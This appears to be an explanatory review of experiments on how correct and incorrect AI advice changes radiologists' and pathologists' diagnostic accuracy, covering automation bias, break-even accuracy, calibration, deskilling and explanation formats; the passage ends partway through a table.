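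Other experiments show that false alarms from an AI can mislead radiologists. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the false label "Abnormal" applied to the whole image and came without a score. Showing readers where to look did not clearly protect them. In a session where a box outlined the supposed cancer, they still asked for unnecessary follow-up in 81% of readings, up from 51%, although with so few readers, chance could just about explain the rise (p = 0.052).

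Experience may matter more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Similarly, in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Trainees may therefore not share the NHS readers' resistance to false marks.

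According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues advise software makers to prioritize reducing missed cancers over reducing false marks, because readers can dismiss false marks. They add that the number of marks should not rise, since the median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. These two aims conflict for any given program, because lowering the score at which it marks a region will catch more cancers but also produce more marks.

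### Advice from "CHEST-AI" or "Dr. S. Johnson"

If radiologists followed wrong advice because they trusted computers too much, they should follow it less when they think it comes from a colleague. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short clinical history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson.

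The radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower, on a scale from 1 to 7, when it was labeled as coming from AI. But the label did not detectably change how accurate their diagnoses were. Radiologists who say they distrust AI may therefore follow its advice as readily as a colleague's.

The radiologists accepted the wrong diagnosis about half the time. Thirty-eight accepted it in both cases, 61 in one, and 39 in neither. Gaube and colleagues call the 38 susceptible, but two cases are too few to show that these radiologists are more susceptible than the others. If every radiologist had decided each case by coin toss, about 35 would have accepted both wrong diagnoses and about 35 would have rejected both.

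Like the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this one had no group without advice. It also counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the radiologist's own alternative was wrong, so the doctors' true accuracy with wrong advice may have been lower than reported.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms after a first opinion from either commercial AI software or another radiologist. The odds that they overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software. This is compatible with the findings of Gaube and colleagues, who changed only the stated source of identical advice. Here the software and the radiologists made different mistakes, and a radiologist may find it easier to recognise a mistake that no colleague would make.

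### Following bad advice without trusting it too much

Clinical papers often call any loss of accuracy under wrong advice "automation bias." But even a reader who correctly weighs advice that is usually right will sometimes follow it when it's wrong, so such a loss doesn't prove that readers gave the advice too much weight.

In an invented example, an AI detects 90% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, and its mistakes are independent of the radiologist's. The radiologist thinks one woman has a 60% chance of cancer, and recalls anyone above 50%. If the AI then finds nothing, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 14%, by Bayes' rule. A radiologist who gives the AI only 0.26 of its proper weight, the figure Agarwal and colleagues estimated for chest X-rays, lowers it to 46% and still doesn't recall her. If the woman does have cancer, the radiologist misses it because of the AI's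 mistake, despite giving the AI too little weight.

The same radiologist can therefore show automation neglect and still be misled by wrong advice. To find out whether radiologists give an AI too much weight, researchers also need to know how radiologists respond when the AI is right, and how often it is right in practice.

### How often the AI was wrong

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested 92 radiologists, far more than most of these studies, on mammograms with some deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Half of the wrong BI-RADS suggestions were too high and half too low. The radiologists tended to follow right and wrong suggestions alike, and neither explanations nor videos about AI's weaknesses did much to prevent this. Dratsch was also one of the researchers, so the study is not a fully independent confirmation of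 the earlier result.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment, led by Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, that varied whether readers saw the AI's suggestion before or after giving their own answer. Six radiologists graded 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. When readers saw the suggestion first, they chose the wrong category it suggested in 36.1% of those cases. When they answered first, they still changed their answer towards the wrong category in 33.9%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some readers who saw the suggestion first might have chosen the wrong category anyway.

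| Experiment | Readers | The AI's errors | Source of the errors | Same cases read without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 39 | 20 of 30 cancers, 12 of 30 healthy cases | Real, selected | Yes, by other readers |
| Gaube and colleagues | 138 radiologists | 2 of 8 cases | Planted | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 of 40 cases | Planted | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 5 | 4 of 45 cancers, 8 of 45 healthy cases | Planted | Yes |
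| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | 92 | 8 of 30 breasts | Planted | No |
| Pesapane's experiment | 6 | At least 60 of 200 cases | Planted | Yes |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | 14 of 40 cancers, 14 of 20 healthy cases | Real, selected | Yes |

The experiments with the most readers didn't also test readers without AI, and most of those that did had 10 readers or fewer. Together they are good evidence that wrong AI output causes mistakes, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many. AI that missed disease made readers less accurate with both real and planted errors, and on both mammograms and chest X-rays.

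In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than software in clinical use should be, which could make the harm look smaller or larger than it is. Readers may become wary if they notice frequent errors, but they have less reason to check software that is nearly always right. The experiment by Bernstein and colleagues had the lowest AI error rate, close to that of actual chest X-ray software, and the harm was still large.

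Radiologists in a clinic may also be in more of a hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct answers for wrong AI advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

How often the AI is wrong matters even more for the total harm to patients. In Taib and colleagues' test set, the software missed 35% of the cancers. If we treat the medians as averages, a 32-point drop in sensitivity on those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by about 11 points, and the AI would have to raise sensitivity on the remaining cancers by 17 points to make up for it. If the software missed only 10% of cancers, the same drop would lower overall sensitivity by about three points, and a gain of less than four points on the others would be enough.

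## When does overriding the AI raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

A radiologist who overrides an AI may correct an error or introduce one. A formula gives the AI accuracy at which the corrections and new errors cancel out.

### The break-even accuracy

Let q be the AI's accuracy, r the chance that the radiologist's final answer is right when the AI is right, and s that chance when the AI is wrong. Then:

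assisted accuracy = qr + (1 − q)s

Compared with the AI alone, the radiologist gains (1 − q)s by correcting its errors and loses q(1 − r) by spoiling its right answers. The gain is larger than the loss when:

q < s / (1 − r + s)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, above which the radiologist would do better to copy the AI. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which included deliberately wrong suggestions, provides values for r and s.

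| Readers | r | s | Break-even AI accuracy | Assisted accuracy, AI right 70% of the time | Assisted accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% | 62% | 74% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 64% | 76% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% | 71% | 79% |

The suggestions in the experiment were right for 28 of 40 mammograms, or 70%, so the 70% column matches the actual experiment. The very experienced readers were about one percentage point more accurate than the suggestions. The inexperienced readers were eight points less accurate, so they would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion.

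With the same habits, even the very experienced readers would be 11 percentage points less accurate than an AI that was right 90% of the time. In every 100 mammograms, they would correct about five of the AI's errors and change about 16 of its right answers to wrong ones.

Overriding the AI raises accuracy when q / (1 − q) is less than s / (1 − r). If the AI is right 95% of the time, its odds of being right are 19 to 1. A reader who corrected 45.5% of its errors would then raise accuracy only if they wrongly overrode less than about 2.4% of its right answers. The very experienced readers wrongly overrode 17.7%.

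### What the calculation assumes

The calculation keeps r and s fixed while q changes, but readers would probably override a very accurate AI less often, which would raise r and lower s. The 90% column therefore shows how much accuracy readers would lose with a better AI if their habits stayed the same. The estimates are also uncertain, especially for the very experienced group, which had only five readers. If that group's true s were 35%, the break-even would be 66%, and if it were 55%, the break-even would be 76%.

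The calculation also assumes that the cases used to estimate r and s are comparable with each other and with those in a clinic. Researchers can plant a wrong suggestion on an easy image, but real software tends to fail on images that people also find hard. Radiologists may therefore correct a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

Accuracy counts all errors equally. In the model Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist should act on a finding when its odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, the radiologist should recall anyone with more than about a 9% chance of cancer. If a radiologist recalls women the AI has cleared and nine in ten of them are healthy, those recalls still do more good than harm, even though they lower accuracy.

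### How one reader makes both mistakes

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 70% and calls anything above 50% positive, but the AI's evidence points the other way. The table compares a reader who gives the AI's evidence full weight with one who uses the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, b = 0.26 for the AI's evidence and d = 0.88 for the reader's own. It assumes for now that the two sources are independent.

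| AI's log-likelihood ratio | Full weight | Estimated weights | Decision with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 46% | 62% | Stays positive |
| −3 | 10% | 49% | Changes to negative |

In the second row, the reader's log-odds start at 0.847 and end at 0.26 × (−3) + 0.88 × 0.847 = −0.034, a probability of about 49%.

In the first row, the AI's evidence should have changed the reader's decision but didn't. If the patient is healthy, the reader rejected good advice. In the second row, the reader changed the decision despite giving the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. If the patient has the disease, the reader followed bad advice.

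A reader who gives the evidence full weight changes the decision once the AI's evidence is 2.3 times as likely in a healthy patient as in a diseased one. With the estimated weights, the reader changes it only once the AI's evidence is about 18 times as likely. The reader therefore ignores much of the AI's useful evidence but still follows strong evidence, which is sometimes wrong.

If the AI's evidence mostly repeats what the reader has already seen, its correct log-likelihood ratio might be −0.5 instead of −3, and the reader's estimate should fall only to 59%. A reader who ignores the overlap lowers it to 49% and changes a decision they should have kept.

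### Counting changes in each direction

To see which mistake lowers accuracy more, researchers can compare each reader's answers to the same case with and without AI. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*. Eight pathologists read digital tissue slides from 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, and answered questions such as whether a tumour began in the lung or spread there from another organ.

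The readers were right in 83.2% of readings without AI and 91.7% with it, while the AI alone was right in 97.7%. The table divides the 5,264 pairs of readings by who was right.

| Without AI, the pathologist was | The AI was | Pairs of readings | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,347 | 4,327 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 797 | 473 | 324 |
| Right | Wrong | 34 | 22 | 12 |
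| Wrong | Wrong | 86 | 4 | 82 |

The AI's right answers led pathologists to correct 473 diagnoses, and its wrong answers led them to abandon 12 correct ones. But in 324 readings, pathologists stuck with a wrong diagnosis even after seeing the right answer. Rejecting good advice was therefore far more common than abandoning a correct diagnosis for bad advice.

Altogether, the pathologists overrode the AI's answer in 371 readings. They were right in 26 of these, the AI was right in 344, and both were wrong in one. The pathologists kept 93.3% of the AI's right answers (r) and corrected 21.7% of its wrong ones (s), which gives a break-even of 76%, far below the AI's actual accuracy. The estimate of s is uncertain because the AI's 120 wrong answers come from only 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists.

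Half of the pathologists used the AI in the first session, so their changes weren't revisions of an earlier unaided answer. Pathologists also vary from one reading to the next. In 20 readings, they were right without AI and wrong with it even though the AI was right. Following the AI can't explain those errors, and similar variation probably accounts for some of the other changes.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues found a much less favourable balance between corrections and new errors. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. These switches corrected 29 wrong estimates and made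 38 correct ones wrong.

A likely reason for the difference is that the AI made substantial errors on about half of these images. It moved more of the experts' estimates to the wrong side of the line than to the right side, but it also reduced their average distance from the true percentage from about 14 points to 12.

### One count, several percentages

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports a 7% "automation bias rate", which is the 38 spoiled estimates divided by all estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong. Other studies use different denominators, which can make the same behaviour look rare or common.

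In Guo and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist was also wrong without AI. The other 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong with AI, which is 10% of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all readings.

They are also 35% of the 34 readings in which the pathologist's first diagnosis was right. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) call this kind of figure the commission-error rate in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, though they used it to test AI agents instead of doctors. Of these percentages, it is the best for judging how well people keep to a right answer, while the share of all readings is better for judging the total harm.

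### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers often ask whether people's reliance on AI is "appropriate". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term to mean telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

Older measures use only the advice and the final answer. As *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains, newer ones also use the person's initial answer, so that they can separate people whom the AI misled from people who were wrong anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them:

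- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

If we treat the readings without AI as initial answers, the pathologists in the study by Guo and colleagues had a relative AI reliance of 59% (473 of 797) and a relative self-reliance of 65% (22 of 34). The two scores are similar, but the first is based on 23 times as many readings. A pathologist who always copied the AI would have scored 100% and 0%, and would have been more accurate than this group.

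Both measures also leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at first, which was more than four-fifths of the pathologists' readings. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from such cases.

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's figure as a share of the initial distance. Someone who goes from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI's 40% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version based on absolute distances and found an average of 0.51. This version ignores direction, so a person who moved away from the AI, from 20% to 10%, would score 0.25. Neither version accounts for whether the advice was right.

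Whether agreeing with the AI counts as over-reliance or appropriate reliance depends on the reference standard. In the knee X-ray experiment by Baltay and colleagues, the expert panel changed the correct answer for five of the 27 images in the main analysis. The students' decisions stayed the same, but 101 decisions to agree with the AI on three of these images were reclassified from over-reliance to appropriate reliance, and 51 on the other two were reclassified the opposite way.

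Radiologists who rarely follow the AI's errors can still be less accurate than the AI alone if they override too many of its right answers. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), three junior radiologists looking for gaps in the lip or palate on ultrasound scans followed the AI in an average of only 9.8% of the cases it got wrong. Their individual rates ranged from 5.9% to 11.8% and could be based on as few as 17 AI errors. By the break-even formula, if an AI is right 95% of the time, a reader who corrects 90% of its errors will still be less accurate than the AI after wrongly overriding more than about 5% of its right answers.

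### What a useful override needs

Disagreeing with the AI is not enough reason to override it. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 cases in 100, and the AI will be right in 18 of those. A radiologist who overrides the AI at every disagreement will be right 80% of the time, the same as without the AI.

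Now suppose the radiologist's 80% accuracy comes from being right 95% of the time in the half of cases where they feel sure, and 65% of the time in the half where they feel unsure.

| Radiologist | Disagreements per 100 cases | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 7 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| Unsure | 19 | 3.25 | 15.75 |

If the radiologist overrides the AI only when sure, their assisted accuracy is 92.5%, higher than that of the radiologist or the AI alone. The gain comes from choosing when to override, since the radiologist has become no better at reading images. This works only if the radiologist's confidence is a good guide to accuracy and the AI makes errors on some of the cases where the radiologist is sure.

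Overriding the AI can raise accuracy when the radiologist has information the AI lacks. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had such information. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, they gave higher probabilities of disease, on average, when the experts had found disease than when the experts had not. One likely source is the clinical history, such as a report of a cough, which the AI never saw.

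The pathologists studied by Guo and colleagues could add little to the AI's accuracy. Without AI, they were right in 85% of the readings where the AI was right, but in only 28% of those where it was wrong. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the unaided pathologist or the AI had it would have been right 98.4% of the time, less than one point above the AI alone.

The pathologists could still have avoided many of their harmful overrides if they had known when to trust the AI. Guo and colleagues later sorted the cases into thirds by the AI's confidence, which the pathologists had not seen. All of the AI's errors were in the least confident third. In the other two thirds, the pathologists rejected about 186 correct answers. Accepting every AI answer in those two thirds would have raised their overall accuracy from 91.7% to about 95.2%.

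In the third of cases where the AI was least confident, it was still right 93.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the pathologists using it. If they had known where the AI was likely to fail, they could have looked harder at those cases, but they would also have needed to recognise which of its answers there were wrong.

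## Which radiologists gain from AI and which lose?

AI makes some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate, and nobody has found a reliable way to predict which. Trainees and doctors from other specialties often gain more than specialists do, but among qualified radiologists, years of experience are a poor predictor of who will benefit.

### How much 140 radiologists differed

Seeing AI predictions barely changed the average error of the 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays, but some may have improved while others got worse. Yu and colleagues checked for this using data from 140 of the radiologists on 15 findings. They measured error as the absolute difference, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a radiologist's probability for a finding and the experts' average probability, and the benefit of AI as the reduction in that error.

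AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4. This range was small compared with the differences in skill, as unaided errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The effects varied more on the broadest question, whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, ranging from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, argues in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* that assistive AI therefore needs to be personalised.

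To personalise AI assistance, a hospital would have to know which radiologists will benefit. Yu and colleagues tried to predict this from three traits: more than six years' experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and previous use of AI tools. They built a prediction from half of the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the rest improved by 0.09. Each figure could be off by about 0.3, so a modest effect might have gone undetected.

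The AI's accuracy on a case was a better predictor of whether radiologists gained from using it. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the experts' answer, seeing it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. In the few cases where the prediction was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by 16.8 points.

### How a bad day can pass for a benefit

Weaker radiologists might be expected to gain most from AI because they have more room to improve. Comparing each radiologist's unaided error with their improvement is not a reliable way to test this, because it would show a benefit even if there were none.

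Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled, each with a true error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect on their accuracy. Without AI, one has an error of 12 by bad luck and the other an error of 8 by good luck. With AI, both have an error of 10. AI seems to have helped the first and hurt the second by two points each. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually bad or good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

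The error arises because luck in the unaided reading enters the comparison twice, once in the baseline and once in the improvement. With a useless AI, the slope relating improvement to unaided error should be zero. Instead it is:

slope = variance of luck / (variance of true error + variance of luck)

If the variance of luck is 1 and the variance of true error is 3, the slope is 0.25. A radiologist who scores one point worse than average without AI will then seem to gain a quarter of a point from software that has no effect.

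Yu and colleagues found a slope of 0.36 (p < 0.001) relating radiologists' improvement with AI to their baseline when they measured both on the same cases. They then measured the two on separate cases, so that luck on a case could not affect both. They also corrected for the remaining noise in the baseline, because noise flattens the slope. After these changes, they could no longer distinguish the relationship from chance.

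Splitting works only if luck on one case is unrelated to luck on the next, so it doesn't protect against a radiologist being tired for a whole batch of unaided cases. For 33 of the 140 radiologists, each session mixed cases with and without AI, which should spread the effects of a bad day over both.

The range of individual effects needs a different correction, because the most extreme results among 140 radiologists are partly due to luck. Yu and colleagues moved each radiologist's result towards the group average, by a larger fraction when the result was noisier. Suppose the average effect is zero, true effects have a variance of 1, and one radiologist shows a gain of three points with a noise variance of 4. The corrected gain is 3 × 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.6 points. The individual ranges above already include this correction.

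Unaided error did predict error with AI well, so the radiologists who were better without AI were mostly still better when everyone had it.

### Knowing how good you are

A radiologist also has to judge when to defer to the AI, which may depend as much on knowing how reliable their own judgment is as on skill. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this with 732 online participants, who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. The researchers measured each participant's ability and calibration (how well their confidence matched their accuracy) on one set of photographs, and the effect of randomly assigned AI help on another. Less able participants gained more from the AI. Among equally able participants, the benefit was 20% larger for each standard deviation of better calibration.

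In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Daniel Martin, one of those researchers, looked for the same pattern among all 227 radiologists. He turned their probabilities into yes-or-no answers, which agreed with the experts 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it. A radiologist's calibration score depends on the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which is five points for someone who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured these traits on cases other than the one used to measure improvement.

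In a model that included both accuracy and calibration, radiologists one standard deviation more accurate than average gained 0.685 percentage points less from AI, and those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.493 points more. Adding these figures to the average gain of 0.52 points gives roughly the following changes in accuracy:

| | Calibration one standard deviation below average | Calibration one standard deviation above average |
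|---|---|---|
| Accuracy one standard deviation below average | +0.7 points | +1.7 points |
| Accuracy one standard deviation above average | −0.7 points | +0.3 points |

Few radiologists are in the group that gains most (less accurate but well calibrated) or the group that loses (more accurate but poorly calibrated), because accuracy and calibration tend to go together. Martin's coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.7 between them. Calibration on its own did not predict gains (−0.009) because well-calibrated radiologists used the AI better but were usually more accurate already and had less to gain.

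### Why the two analyses differ

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In Martin's data too, accuracy alone was not quite a statistically significant predictor of improvement (p = 0.052), and the result became clearer only when he added calibration. He also measured improvement differently. A radiologist who moves from 60% to 90% on a finding that is present has reduced their error, but their yes-or-no answer hasn't changed. He also included 87 radiologists whom the earlier analysis's code had left out, those assigned to see the AI's prediction only after a first reading.

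The newer result is fragile, as the breakdown by experimental design shows. Coefficients are in percentage points per standard deviation.

| Radiologists included | Number | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 227 | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |
| Design 1, different cases with and without AI | 159 | −0.748 (p = 0.061) | +0.481 (p = 0.174) |
| Design 2, same cases in separate sessions | 33 | −0.412 (p = 0.004) | +0.153 (p = 0.302) |
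| Design 3, AI added at a second look | 35 | −0.697 (p = 0.052) | +0.812 (p = 0.009) |
| The 140 on the earlier analysis's list | 140 | −0.431 (p = 0.195) | +0.337 (p = 0.246) |

The signs never change, and smaller groups give less certain results. A bigger worry is that the calibration result relies on design 3, in which radiologists saw the AI's suggestions while looking at the X-ray a second time. Well-calibrated radiologists might be better at correcting themselves on a second look, with or without AI. Without design 3, the calibration coefficient falls to 0.393 (p = 0.132). The result is also unclear under a finer measure of calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the finding was present (p = 0.238). But it was stronger when other participants' answers replaced the experts' as the reference standard (0.671, p = 0.001).

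Caplin and colleagues preregistered their analysis of the online participants, but Martin didn't preregister the analysis of the radiologists. The evidence that self-knowledge helps people use AI is therefore stronger for the online participants than for the radiologists.

### Strong readers and the old CAD

CAD may have harmed some of the best mammogram readers, a result the researchers had not expected. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the British trial of R2 ImageChecker, which had found no average effect on its 50 readers. They ranked the readers by the sum of their sensitivity and specificity without CAD, and the cancers by how many readers had missed them without it.

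With CAD, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 extra detections in 1,980 readings. The six strongest readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hard cancers (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings. CAD had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the hard ones, so the strong readers may have been reassured when CAD left a cancer unmarked.

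Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. The six readers were classed as strongest partly because of how many cancers they found without CAD, and the same readings were the baseline for measuring harm. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, since readers' overall scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity (p = 0.08). But that result is borderline, and the six found more of the hard cancers unaided than the others did (40% against 29%). The researchers also chose the cut-offs after seeing where CAD seemed to help and harm, and they call the analysis exploratory.

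### Trainees and doctors who are not radiologists

Comparing trainees with specialists avoids part of this problem, because a job title doesn't depend on luck in the unaided session. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists generally gained most. In a brain MRI study described in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, AI raised trainees' rate of correct diagnoses from 30% to 55% but did not help specialists.

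Many of these studies have very few readers. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the less experienced group consisted of one junior radiologist and two emergency doctors, whose average AUC rose from 0.735 to 0.818 with AI. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis on lung nodules, reports a sensitivity gain of 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against comparing the two figures because the senior one comes from a single study and the studies defined "junior" differently.

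*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a much larger comparison in screening practice. With AI, 60 general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, up from 3.76, while 35 breast specialists showed no significant change. However, the AI also sent breast specialists suspicious cases that the first reader had cleared, so some of the general radiologists' gain may be due to the specialists' review.

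These results are compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding on experience. Everyone in their sample was a practising radiologist, and six years in the job makes much less difference than specialist training does. The AI in their study also had almost no average benefit, which left little for any trait to predict.

Less experienced readers can also change their answers more without becoming more accurate. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, residents gave higher suspicion scores with AI, but the group as a whole barely improved. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) compares junior radiologists' reports with their seniors' corrections. After one Beijing hospital introduced AI, the juniors' rate of missed nodules fell from 8.4% to 5.2%, but their false-positive rate rose from 2.4% to 9.8%. The seniors could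 also see the AI's output, so it may have changed the standard used to judge the juniors.

### Does using AI wear away skill?

A radiologist who gains from AI today might lose some ability to work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of this in clinicians, and it concerns colonoscopy. After four Polish centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics quoted in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) point out that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of growths found per procedure did not clearly fall.

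There is even less evidence from radiology. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, had three senior radiologists reread 980 chest CT scans they had first reported before using AI. The radiologists reported nodules in 37.8% of the scans originally, 26.5% when they stopped using AI after about 26 months, and 43.2% after three months without it.

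The recovery suggests a change in habits more than a lasting loss of skill. But the final figure is above the starting one, so something other than AI must also have changed. The first readings were ordinary clinical reports, and the later ones were a research exercise based on the images alone. Nobody established which nodules were real, and most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test, in which researchers give AI to randomly chosen teams and periodically assess everyone's performance without it. This would distinguish lost skill from changes in effort or patients.

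### Choosing and training the readers

Since no trait reliably predicts benefit, Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with the AI on representative cases. Such a test would need many cases. In Martin's data, the change in accuracy from AI had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across individual readings, so one radiologist's average gain over 60 cases would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points. That is larger than any effect in the table of predicted changes. Reducing the margin to one point would take roughly 340 cases, each read with and without AI. If a hospital gave AI to the radiologists who did worst in the last audit, they would probably improve even if the software had no effect.

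Another option is to teach radiologists to judge their own accuracy, though the direct evidence comes from lay people. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers calibrated some participants' confidence in their own answers. These participants more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, and only they ended up more accurate than the AI. Their answers before seeing the AI's had also improved, so better use of advice was only part of the gain.

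AI can also be used to train radiologists, and its benefit is then measured by how well they read afterwards. A small randomised study in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* divided 12 residents learning breast ultrasound into three groups. Those who learned with CAD scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource* reports a randomised trial in thyroid ultrasound in which teachers helped residents learn from the AI's inconsistent answers to different views. These residents were more accurate than the control group immediately after the course, but the trial did not establish an advantage in accuracy four weeks later.

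## Does the way the AI's output is shown change the result?

Changing how the AI's output is shown can change radiologists' accuracy by several percentage points. But many changes only make radiologists follow the AI more or less, whether it is right or wrong, which replaces one kind of mistake with another. The best evidence of a real gain is for boxes around suspected disease and for draft reports. No format has clearly made radiologists more accurate than the AI alone.

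### Boxes, examples and reasons

In 2022, 220 doctors in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, took part in a randomised experiment on AI explanations. Each read the eight chest X-rays that Gaube and colleagues had used, then saw a diagnosis from a fictitious AI. Some doctors also saw a box around the part of the image that supported the diagnosis (a local explanation). Others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison (a global explanation). The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

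| Explanation | Doctors correct when the advice was right | Doctors correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Doctors who saw boxes accepted correct advice more often. The small difference when the advice was wrong could easily be due to chance. The boxes also led doctors to adopt the AI's answer faster, even when it was wrong, so they seem to have increased trust without helping doctors judge when to trust the AI.

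Across all eight X-rays, doctors were still correct more often with boxes (about 76% of readings) than with examples (about 71%), because the advice was right 75% of the time. With boxes, doctors were about as accurate as the advice itself.

The boxes helped most with a broken rib, which 64% of doctors diagnosed correctly when shown a box and 46% when shown an example. A rib fracture is easy to overlook, so the box may have helped mainly by showing doctors where to look. Three expert radiologists prepared the boxes, and real software may place them less accurately. Every doctor received some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

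Language models can explain a diagnosis in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

| Advice | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists who followed wrong advice |
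|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25–31% |
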